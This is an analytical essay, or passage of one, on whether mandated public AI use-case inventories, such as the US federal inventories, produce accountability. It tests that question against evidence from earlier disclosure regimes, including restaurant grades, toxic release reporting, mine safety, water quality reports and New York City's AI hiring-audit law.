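# Whether Mandated Public AI Use-Case Inventories Produce Accountability

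## What a public AI use-case inventory is, and what accountability would mean

An AI use-case inventory is a published list of the AI systems a government body uses or plans to use, and the purpose of each. Civilian agencies of the US federal government must publish one every year, and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets the rules, combines them into a single public file. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened similar city registers in 2020, and other governments followed. Several newer laws require the largest AI developers to publish how they manage the risks of their models. These duties all rest on the idea that an organization required to publish this information will also have to answer for what it does.

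The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) calculates a Care Assessment Needs Score for its patients, an estimate of how likely each one is to be hospitalized or to die within a set period. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, followed the department's entry for this score from one year's file to the next. Some of its fields look like this:

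| Field | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Care Assessment Needs Score | Care Assessment Needs Score |
| Agency | Veterans Affairs | Veterans Affairs |
| Use case ID | (no such column that year) | VA-24-5501 |
| Data behind the model | Demographics, medical conditions, lab results, medications, use of health care, social circumstances and history, vital signs | blank |
| Demographic variables the model uses | Race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age, socioeconomic status | blank |
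| Involves personally identifiable information? | No | blank |

The "no" in 2024 is surprising for a model that runs on patients' lab results and medications, but somebody could at least have asked the department about it. The 2025 file lists the score but gives much less information about what goes into it.

The full form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) has 23 fields for an ordinary use, including the problem the AI should solve, the expected benefits, the system's outputs, how far along it is, who built it and whether it has a security approval. Nine more apply to a deployed use that the agency itself has classed as "high-impact", which roughly means that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agency staff write many of the answers in their own words.

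### The legal basis

The inventory requirement began with Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020. Section 5 required each agency to list its current and planned uses of AI every year, except classified or sensitive ones (Federal Register, 2020). Agencies also had to check their existing systems against the order's nine principles, which include accuracy, regular monitoring and accountability. Within 120 days, they had to write a plan to fix or retire each system that fell short. They then had to share their lists with other agencies and, as far as practicable, with the public.

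Publication came at the end of an internal agency process, and the agency's own designated official approved the plans. Under its standard closing clause, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so someone who believes an agency has left a system off its list cannot use the order to sue.

Congress put the inventory into statute two years later with the Advancing American AI Act, part of Public Law 117-263 of December 23, 2022, and now a note in Title 40 of the U.S. Code. Section 7225 directs OMB to require every agency head to keep, share and publish an inventory, starting within 60 days of enactment and "continuously thereafter for a period of 5 years". On the most natural reading, this duty lapses in February 2028, five years after the 60-day deadline of February 21, 2023. It lapses in December 2027 if one counts from enactment, as two other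 sections of the Act expressly do. After that, the inventories will rest on the executive order, which has no end date but which any president can revoke, and on OMB memoranda, which OMB can rewrite.

OMB has already rewritten the inventory rules once. Under President Biden, it issued *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as M-24-10, which required agencies to list each use individually at least once a year and, from 2024, to give extra detail on uses that affect rights or safety. In April 2025, under President Trump, OMB replaced it with *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, which kept the yearly inventory. The requirement has now survived two changes of administration.

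Large parts of the government's AI fall outside these rules. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies publish no inventory. Other agencies leave out AI that is part of a national security system. They also leave out basic and applied research, unless it aims to produce a tool for the agency, already influences decisions about individuals, or has an agreed path into operations. The 2020 order did not cover independent regulators, but the Act and the memoranda do, so the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* cites M-25-21 as its basis, not the order. Agencies now report ordinary office software that includes AI, which the order exempted, on a separate form that each agency fills in once.

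Agencies may also report a use to OMB but withhold it from the public where release would conflict with the law, for example under the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. OMB lets them withhold only the details that need it, and forbids withholding a use to hide inefficiency, a violation of law or an administrative error, or to avoid embarrassment. Readers of the public file cannot tell whether an agency has followed these rules. M-24-10 partly addressed this by requiring agencies to publish yearly totals of the uses they did not list individually. Under its 2025 instructions, OMB asks for a much narrower count, covering only withheld uses for which the agency has waived a risk-management requirement.

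### How large the inventories are

Before the order took effect, a 2020 census found 157 AI uses across 64 of 142 federal agencies. The combined files have grown quickly since then.

| Combined file | Entries | Agencies with entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 21 |
| 2024, first version (December 2024) | 1,757 | 37 |
| 2024, final version (January 2025) | 2,133 | 41 |
| 2025 (April 2026) | 3,611 | 41 |

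Press reports disagree on how much the number of disclosed federal AI uses rose in 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the increase at 105%, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts it at nearly 70%. Both outlets calculated correctly, but from different versions of the 2024 inventory. The first version listed 1,757 uses, and *AI in Action* (2025), by Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, puts the number of agencies in it at 37. Agencies kept filing, and by January 23, 2025, the total had reached 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

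Most of the 376 late entries seem to have come from the Justice Department. MeriTalk's *Feds Double AI Use Cases in 2024 to 1700* reported 227 uses affecting rights or safety in the December version. The final version had 351, and the difference of 124 is exactly the number of such uses that Justice listed among its 240 uses. Transportation (66 uses) and Education (54) would account for nearly all of the rest if they also filed late.

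The fair comparison is between the final files, which show a 69% increase. Even that overstates the growth in the government's use of AI. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, but a NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's actual use had not changed much and that it had started to list research projects it previously left out. Without NASA in either year, the total rose from 2,115 to 3,186, or about 51%. Clearer instructions from OMB probably explain some of the remaining increase, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) points out, though Brookings thinks that real use grew as well.

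Many entries also describe systems that are planned, being piloted, or retired. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, found that most entries in the fiscal 2022 inventories were plans, and that agencies reported current use in only about 200 cases. In the 2025 file, roughly 9% of entries describe retired systems. Among entries that give a stage, nearly 60% are at the pilot stage or earlier.

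Agency counts are similarly confusing. Brookings counts 41 agencies that listed at least one use in 2025. Government Executive reported 56 "submitting agencies" without explaining the figure, and Das and colleagues found 45 in the separate file for commercial products. The most likely explanation is that the 56 includes agencies that sent OMB only the commercial form. For entries about particular systems, 41 is the relevant count.

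### What supporters said inventories would do

The 2020 order was based on the argument that the public will accept government AI only if people trust it, so agencies must use AI in ways that earn trust. It was also meant to help agencies learn from each other's uses. FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* sums up the original aims as transparency, coordination between agencies, and better-informed policy.

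The Act's four stated purposes are to make the country more competitive, to turn research into working applications, to modernize agencies in line with American values such as privacy and civil rights, and to test AI for the government's own missions. Transparency is not among them. The Act also encourages OMB to set up a central public directory, whose intended readers include vendors ("those wishing to do business with the Federal Government").

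Officials who run the inventories have mostly described them as management tools. An announcement of the 2024 release, reposted in OrangeSlices AI's *OMB releases 2024 AI Use Case Inventory for 37 Federal Agencies*, argued that "you can't improve on what you don't measure". The Department of Justice's *AI Inventory* lists innovation and efficiency among its purposes. HHS, the health department, planned to use its list to engage its sister agencies. OMB's *2025 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* still gives transparency as a reason, along with a newer one, demonstrating American leadership in AI.

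Supporters outside government have hoped that inventories would bring something closer to scrutiny. Brookings recommends better inventories as a way to build public trust. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, treats the entries as evidence of how agencies behave. She told FedScoop that when VA's 2025 entries dropped detail about safeguards, she became less confident that the people running the systems were taking care.

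In M-25-21, OMB tells agencies that they must be "accountable to the taxpayer" and gives the annual inventory as the first example of what that involves, but it does not explain how a taxpayer would use the inventory to hold an agency to account.

### From accountability to four tests

The most widely used definition of accountability comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). He defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. All of these parts have to be present. The consequences need not be formal penalties or follow every time, but they have to be possible. Bovens says explicitly that transparency alone is not enough, because information can be open to everyone without any particular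 body having the job of examining it.

In the federal inventories, the agency is the actor and the entry is its explanation, or the start of one. The forum is harder to identify. Agencies have to report to OMB and, according to Government Executive, to no other office. OMB can ask questions, but it is awkwardly placed to judge the answers because the memorandum that keeps the inventory requirement in place also directs agencies to adopt AI faster. Congress and GAO have their own powers and can choose to use the inventory. Reporters, advocacy groups and people affected by the systems can read it, but the inventory rules do not entitle them to a reply.

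The definition gives four things to check. Coverage is whether the list is complete, since nobody can question an agency about a system they have never heard of. Content is whether an entry has enough information for a reader to form a question or a judgment. Use is whether somebody in a position to question the agency reads the entries and acts on them. Response is whether the agency changes what it does when the judgment goes against it.

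VA's patient score shows how an entry can pass one test and fail the next. It passed on coverage in both 2024 and 2025 because it was listed each year. In 2024 it did reasonably well on content, because a reader could learn that race or ethnicity fed into the score, but in 2025 it failed on that point. Suppose, hypothetically, that a veterans' group had wanted to know in 2024 why a health score used race. If the group never opened the inventory, the entry would fail on use, however complete it was. If the group read the entry and wrote to the department, but got only a polite reply and the department never looked at the question again, the entry would pass on use and fail on response.

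An inventory can meet a later test without meeting the earlier ones, though. An official who has to write an entry may look hard at a system for the first time and drop it before any outsider reads the entry, so conduct would change with no forum involved. The 2020 order's instruction to fix or retire systems relied on something like this. It would be a real benefit of inventories, even if it is not accountability in Bovens's sense. An unchanged system does not prove failure either, since a sound system that stands up to questioning should stay as it is. It is therefore hard to judge response from a single entry. The most important evidence is what agencies did after someone raised a well-founded objection.

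## Disclosure rules that changed behaviour

Governments made other organizations publish facts about themselves long before anyone listed AI systems, and economists have measured the effects. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, gives the best-known explanation of why such rules sometimes work, which it calls the "action cycle". A law gives people such as diners or investors new information. They consider it in a decision they were already going to make, and some of them choose differently. The organization notices the change, realizes that the published information caused it, and improves whatever the information describes. The next round of figures then reflects the improvement.

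Any of these steps can fail. Diners can't use a hygiene score that sits in a county office, and a household served by only one water company can't switch. A business that loses customers may mistakenly blame the weather. An organization that understands what happened can still improve the figure without fixing the underlying problem. Of the four tests, the cycle covers use and response. It differs from accountability as Bovens defines it, because diners who stay away impose a consequence without asking the restaurant to explain itself.

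### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants post a hygiene grade in the window, starting in January 1998. County inspectors had already been scoring restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, used inspection records, tax data on the revenue of 13,544 restaurants, and hospital admissions across California. The hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Revenue was unrelated to scores before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A took in about 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of the state.

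The hospital result made the study famous. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world later adopted restaurant grades. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators cited the illness finding in 61% of the adoption debates it identified. Fung, Graham and Weil used Los Angeles as their model of a successful disclosure rule.

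Ho and colleagues then collected much longer runs of data and found that the illness result does not hold up. Southern California had gone through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history just before the grades arrived. The main source seems to have been a single large egg ranch, and producers responded with testing, vaccination and stricter safety procedures. Salmonella was therefore falling across the region anyway, including in Orange County, which has not graded restaurants in modern times:

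| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (Los Angeles introduces grades) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

When Ho and colleagues ran the original analysis on the other southern counties, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, they got almost the same "effect".

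Jin and Leslie used other digestive illnesses, such as ulcers, as a second comparison, since the grades shouldn't affect them. In these years, foodborne admissions were falling across California while admissions for other digestive illnesses were rising. The original statistical model allowed the two kinds of illness to diverge only in Los Angeles, so its estimate of the grades' effect included a gap that was opening up across the whole state. With southern California as the comparison group, correcting this removed the effect.

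Jin and Leslie (2019), in their reply to *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, pointed out that Los Angeles still improved compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant, and suggested that the grades might have had spillover effects in neighboring counties. This is hard to believe because, as Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) note in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, southern California covers over 55,000 square miles and the decline began in 1994. The supposed effect also appears at full size in the first quarter of 1998, when inspectors could not yet have graded most of the county's 20,000 or so restaurants. Adding two earlier years of data to the corrected model leaves no significant effect, whichever part of California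 serves as the comparison.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. The revenue result is good evidence that diners in Los Angeles acted on a simple grade. The scores are weak evidence that kitchens became cleaner, because Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital data to rule out the possibility that inspectors had simply become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project, a research program that Fung, Graham and Weil founded, reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient over time. It also reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego.

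According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg found that after New York City later introduced its own grades, salmonella infections there fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state. Their comparison has the same weakness as the Los Angeles one, since anything else that changed the city's food supply in those years would also affect the figure.

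### Pollution, mines and investors

The Toxics Release Inventory grew out of a 1986 law that made companies report each year how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, an article in the California Law Review, stresses that the law demanded little else and did not make companies cut their emissions or pay fines for them. Reported releases still fell a good deal, and the program became a standard example of regulation by disclosure.

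The evidence for how this happened starts with share prices. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that on the day in June 1989 when the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) first released the figures, companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4.1 million in market value, relative to what the movement of the whole market would predict. Journalists were also more likely to write about companies with higher pollution figures. *Information as Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their reported emissions by more than others in their industry.

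This fits the action cycle well, but the program as a whole has no comparison group, because nobody had collected comparable emissions figures before the law and every covered plant had to start reporting at once. As Bui noted in 2005 in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, most of the existing evidence came from studies of share prices, which can't establish that disclosure caused the fall in emissions. Companies were also responding to ordinary pollution rules in the same years, and the ones that investors punished most may have had more pollution that was cheap to cut.

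The other problem is that companies supplied the numbers themselves. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the reports with readings from EPA air monitors and found that large reported drops were not always matched by similar drops in the air. It also used Benford's law, which says that figures from many natural sources begin with 1 more often than 2, 2 more often than 3, and so on. If monitor readings follow this pattern and the companies' figures don't, someone may be guessing or making numbers up. Later work is more reassuring, at least for lead. *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved* (Zahran, Iverson and colleagues, 2014) used a similar test around a 2001 change in EPA rules.

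It is less clear whether residents used the data. Earlier researchers found no effect on household behaviour, but Sanders, an economist at the College of William and Mary, found that people revised their beliefs about local pollution when the inventory gave them more data.

A later rule for mining companies is a cleaner test, because the Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal mine inspectorate, was already posting injuries and safety citations on its website. In 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act required mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat this information in their quarterly and annual financial reports, and to make a separate filing whenever inspectors found an imminent danger.

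Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett compared mines whose owners had to disclose safety records in their financial reports under the Dodd-Frank Act with mines whose owners did not. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change*, citations fell by about 11% and injuries by 13%, while productivity fell by 0.9%. Woody reports in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change* that the sample included 151 SEC-registered owners and that the researchers counted citations per hour of inspection, which guards against a drop caused by fewer inspections.

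Investors seemed to react to the new filings, even though the same facts were already public. When a company reported an imminent-danger order in a financial filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the inspectorate's website, and the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse. Apparently few investors had been checking the website.

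The main weakness is that listed mining companies differ from private ones. *Is Public Equity Deadly* (Gilje and Wittry, 2022) found that listed coal companies tend to be more productive and have poorer workplace safety. A constant difference would not matter, because Christensen and his co-authors compared changes over time. But in April 2010, three months before Dodd-Frank became law, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine, which a listed company owned. Other listed companies may have had reasons to improve safety that were unrelated to financial filings. The productivity loss makes it more likely that the safety improvement was real, since a company that was only hiding injuries better would have had little reason to produce less.

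### When doctors improved the score

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published individual hospitals' patient outcomes for heart bypass surgery to help patients choose well and push hospitals to do better. But hospitals could also improve their results by operating on healthier people.

*Is More Information Better* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) used national Medicare records to compare elderly heart patients in these two states with patients elsewhere. Patients and hospitals became better matched, which was one of the benefits supporters wanted. But according to a University of Bristol summary of the study, hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that did not count towards the report cards. On balance, patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest, and spending rose. The study covers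 only the early years, so it doesn't show whether better statistics or more experience later fixed the problem.

Every step of the action cycle worked here, in that hospitals cared what people would do with the figures and changed their behaviour accordingly. But the published measure left out patients who never got an operation. States adjusted their figures for how sick patients were, but doctors know more about a patient than any adjustment formula includes. Similarly, if readers judge a public agency by how many high-risk AI systems it lists, the agency can improve its record by deciding that some of them are not high-risk.

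### Water utilities, which can't lose their customers

Water utilities are the closest comparison to government agencies, because most customers can't switch suppliers and governments run many of the utilities. Since 1999, every US community water system has had to produce an annual report on its water, including any violations of federal limits. Systems with at least 10,000 customers must mail the report to them. Those with 501 to 9,999 must publish it, for example in a local newspaper, and smaller ones only need to provide it on request.

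Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 drinking water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, they report that large systems had been violating the rules about once every two years. After these systems had to mail reports, their total violations fell by 30% to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40% to 57%, compared with systems that did not have to mail anything.

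The number of violations can fall without the water getting cleaner, though. In *Sampling out*, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe studied the federal rule on bacteria. A larger system passes if no more than 5% of its samples in a month test positive, so a manager who sees a few bad results can take extra samples until the percentage drops. They found that some Massachusetts systems did this, and that there would otherwise have been a significant number of additional violations. The practice would distort the estimated effect of the mailed reports only if the reports made it more common.

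Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States*, repeated the exercise with 46,900 systems across the country. For each disclosure requirement, they matched every system large enough to be covered with a similar but smaller system that faced a weaker requirement, and compared how violations changed from 1990 to 2001. The requirement to publish a report reduced health-based violations by about a third, from about 12 a year per 100 systems to roughly eight. The effect lasted through all four years of data that followed. Fung, Graham and Weil had expected it to fade, because utilities gained little from disclosing and there were no citizen groups to press them.

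The national study supports the idea that disclosure works, but its evidence that mailing matters is less clear. Baker and colleagues found no significant difference between systems that had to mail reports and similar ones that only had to publish them, although they did find a small extra effect of mailing in a model that pooled all the systems. They conclude that the fact of disclosure probably matters more than its format. This conclusion is less secure because the main result is not robust to leaving out the 4,147 systems with more than 10,000 customers. These are about a fifth of the systems that had to publish, and they are also the ones that had to mail. If they drive the result, it is hard to separate the effect of publishing from that of mailing.

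It is also unclear why the utilities improved. Losing customers can't be the reason, because governments own half of the systems, nonprofits own most of the rest, and drinking water is such a small share of household water use that a switch to bottled water would barely affect sales. Bennear and Olmstead, who studied Massachusetts, thought that utilities were responding to actual or expected political pressure. They doubted that the reports had taught managers anything, since utilities already had to send the same results to the state.

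In the national data, however, Baker and colleagues found no consistent sign that utilities responded more in richer, better-educated or more Democratic counties, which they took as evidence against political pressure. They now think the most likely explanation is that preparing the reports led utilities to improve their own processes. I think the evidence for this explanation is thin.

People of every income and party dislike bacteria in their water, so political pressure need not vary much between counties. The timing is more informative, because violations were already lower in 1998 and the first reports did not go out until 1999. Managers knew that the reports would include the 1998 violations, and they seem to have acted before any customer had read one. They may have expected embarrassment, or utilities may have started paying closer attention to violations, but the data can't distinguish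 between these explanations.

### What the successes share, and what an agency could match

| Case | Comparable measure | Who could act on it | What the publisher could lose | Who checked the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | One letter per restaurant | Diners | Revenue | County inspectors set the grade |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Amount of each chemical released | Investors, reporters | Share value | Mostly nobody, though researchers could use EPA monitors |
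| Mine safety | Citations and injuries | Investors | Share value, fund ownership | Federal inspectors issued the citations |
| Water reports | Violations of federal limits | Customers, with few options | Unclear, perhaps reputation | State regulators, imperfectly |

Four conditions recur in these cases: a measure that readers can compare, an identifiable user with a decision to make, a publisher who is affected by that decision, and somebody who checks the figures. They may not all be necessary, since the water case meets the second and third only loosely and still has one of the better-supported effects.

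A government agency could publish comparable measures of its AI systems, although they do such different jobs that a single grade for all of them would mean little. Phillip Leslie made a similar point about his own restaurant study in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005). He said a report card on health insurers would not mean the same thing to everyone, because some people want low costs and others want the best care. Water systems also differ, but their reports compare each one with a legal limit. An agency could likewise report whether an AI system had passed a required test by the deadline, or how many of its decisions people had appealed and won.

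People affected by a government agency's AI are less able to act on disclosures by going elsewhere. A veteran, for example, can't take their medical records to another department with a better risk score. But disclosure can still help them if other people use the information, as miners benefited from the mining rule because investors read the filings. For an agency, those readers would be the congressional committees and White House budget officials who decide its funding every year. The mining case also suggests putting the information in documents they already read, since publishing the same facts on a separate website had much less effect.

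Whether disclosure puts pressure on an agency depends on whether anyone ties money, permission or public criticism to what it publishes. Agencies have no sales or share price to lose, but officials care about budgets and hearings. The results for water utilities give some reason for optimism, because half the sample were publicly owned monopolies. But those utilities were reporting breaches of limits that regulators could enforce, so the reports added to existing pressure.

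Agencies are best placed to meet the last condition, since GAO and the inspectors general can already examine their records. Reviewers have to look for missing tests as well as bad results. Baker and colleagues cite a GAO estimate that states correctly passed on 76% of health-based water violations to the EPA, but only about 16% of failures to monitor or report. An agency that never tests an AI system has no bad result to publish, so a reviewer who checks only the published figures would miss the failure to test.

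## Disclosure rules that produced boilerplate

Disclosure rules worked for mines and water systems, but lawmakers also require disclosure about mortgages, medical treatment, insurance, privacy and much else. Much of the resulting disclosure is boilerplate, standard wording that satisfies the legal duty but contains nothing specific to the case.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Law professors Omri Ben-Shahar of Chicago and Carl Schneider of Michigan think the whole method of mandated disclosure is a mistake. They made the argument in a 2010 working paper, *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, which became a law review article in 2011 and a book in 2014. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of the book, Ben-Shahar wrote that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

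Their argument is that a mandate needs three groups of people to do their part, and that each group usually has reasons not to.

Lawmakers have to pick the right information and ask for it clearly. But disclosure costs the government almost nothing and offends few people, so it is an attractive response to any scandal, even when it doesn't suit the problem. When a mandate fails, lawmakers tend to ask for more disclosure. Hardly anyone adds up all the requirements, although each new form leaves readers with less attention for the others.

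Organizations subject to a disclosure rule must interpret it and explain themselves well. Many would rather not, and a long document that few people read is an easy way to comply.

Finally, recipients have to read, understand and use the information. The subject is often unfamiliar and complicated, and many of them would prefer advice to data. US home loans, for example, come with 50 different disclosure forms.

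A mandate fails if any one of the three groups fails. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that a failed mandate can hurt the people it was supposed to help. A lawmaker who has passed a disclosure rule may feel no need to pass a stronger one, and a company can point to the signed form when a customer complains. In a later essay, *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015), they told policymakers to work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help.

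Critics replied that this goes too far. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* argued that the book ignores many cases where disclosure seems to work. *TMI?*, Bubb's review of the book, treats how best to design disclosure as an open question.

The reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider that matters most for AI inventories is that an inventory, like the mine-safety filings, can work through a few expert readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly study forms that a business hands to a customer. A customer who misreads a mortgage form loses money, and nobody else can read it for them. Their evidence about overwhelmed consumers therefore has little bearing on inventories.

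The other two parts of the argument still apply. A government can require an inventory with little effort, and the agency that runs a system also writes its entry.

### Company filings, minerals and slavery statements

Companies give investors a lot of boilerplate, even though investors are the expert readers Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critics have in mind. Since 2005, the SEC has required public companies to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Warning of a risk puts a company in a better position if investors later sue, so lawyers have good reason to include every risk they can think of.

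The accounting researchers Travis Dyer, Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence analyzed annual reports from 1996 to 2013 and found that they became longer, more repetitive and less specific. Three of the 150 topics the researchers identified, including risk factors, accounted for virtually all of the extra length.

The risk sections do contain some useful information, though. John Campbell and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more of them and that share prices responded to the disclosures. In 2020, the SEC tried to separate the useful part from the rest by telling companies to move risks that could apply to any business to the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

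The Dodd-Frank Act, which produced the mine-safety filings, also requires companies to investigate whether the tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold in their products came from the Democratic Republic of the Congo or its neighbors, where armed groups have profited from mining. GAO reviews a sample of the filings each year. In 2014, the first year, it estimated that 30% of companies could say after an initial inquiry whether their minerals came from the region. That share rose to 49% in 2015 and then grew more slowly, reaching 56% in 2018. In 2024, GAO concluded that the rule had not made eastern Congo more peaceful.

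A company's admission that it doesn't know where its tin came from is useful to readers, and GAO could track progress only because companies made that admission in a form it could count. But most companies buy their metal through several layers of suppliers and depend on what those suppliers tell them. Federal inspectors had already established the facts in the mine-safety filings, but nobody does the same for a shipment of ore.

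Laws on slavery statements require even less. A 2010 California law makes large retailers and manufacturers disclose what they do about slavery and trafficking in their supply chains. Britain's Modern Slavery Act of 2015 requires a yearly statement from businesses with a turnover of at least £36 million. Under both laws, a company can comply by stating that it does nothing. In 2019, an independent review for the British government estimated that more than a third of the businesses covered had not complied at all, and attributed this to weak enforcement and confusion about the duty. The government had not published a list of the businesses that owed a statement, so outsiders could not easily tell which businesses had failed to produce one.

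Congress took a different approach to forced labor in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act bans imports of goods made with that labor, so companies cannot comply by publishing a well-written statement while still importing those goods.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks job applicants. An employer that uses such a tool must hire an independent auditor every year to test it for bias by race and sex, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants about the tool.

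The audit reports an "impact ratio" for each group, which is the rate at which the tool selects that group divided by the rate for the most-selected group. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer to post a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the fall of 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about, for example, warehouse or restaurant jobs. About a year later, Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring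 Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that a crowd-sourced tracker listed only 25 companies with posted audits.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether these figures reflect the widespread noncompliance they suggest. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one owes an audit, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool, and doesn't have to publish that decision.

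*Null Compliance* lists seven possible reasons for finding no disclosures on an employer's website. Some are lawful, such as the employer having no such tool, deciding that its tool falls outside the law, or sending its notices by email. Others are not, such as keeping an unfavorable audit private. The paper uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing document is not evidence of compliance or of a violation. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 answered, and 23 of those said that the law did not apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for New York jobs in order to comply, the only such change in conduct the researchers heard of.

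The published audit results were also suspiciously good. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios fell below 0.8, yet auditors told the same research group in interviews that many, perhaps most, tools on the market fall below that threshold. Some said clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Before the study began, one employer had taken down a report with two ratios below 0.8.

Staying silent could be a sensible choice for a company's lawyers. The fine is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, while a bad audit could be evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. Honest publication carried more legal risk than silence, so companies were probably least likely to publish audits of the tools with the worst results.

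The city could have asked questions that students couldn't. In December 2025, the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, published a review of the first two years of enforcement of the city's AI hiring law, Local Law 144. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The city relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to its hotline never reached the department responsible. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that a hotline worker told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer.

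The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations. The companies' names came from lists of posted audits, so neither check covered employers that had posted none. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations but, as Timko and Schmidt note, declined to look for violations beyond those reported in complaints, to find out why there were so few complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations.

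### What AI developers publish about their training data

California's AB 2013, in force since the start of 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares this law and its European counterpart with what the disclosed information was supposed to achieve. Daniel Ho, who led the re-examination of the Los Angeles restaurant grades, co-wrote the paper.

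Shen and colleagues argue that the disclosure duty doesn't match its goals. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a company trained its model on her book. She needs a way to submit the title and get a yes or no, but neither law requires companies to offer one. California requires them to say only whether the data includes any copyrighted material. Google's answer is a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, from search to YouTube, which says that datasets "may include or reference" such material. OpenAI's is similarly general. Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three, but Shen and colleagues don't think any of them is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

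The vagueness was partly deliberate. Early drafts of the bill would have required "a description" of the datasets. After industry objected over trade secrets, legislators changed this to "a high-level summary" and let developers give ranges instead of exact counts. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, still sued to block the law, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech.

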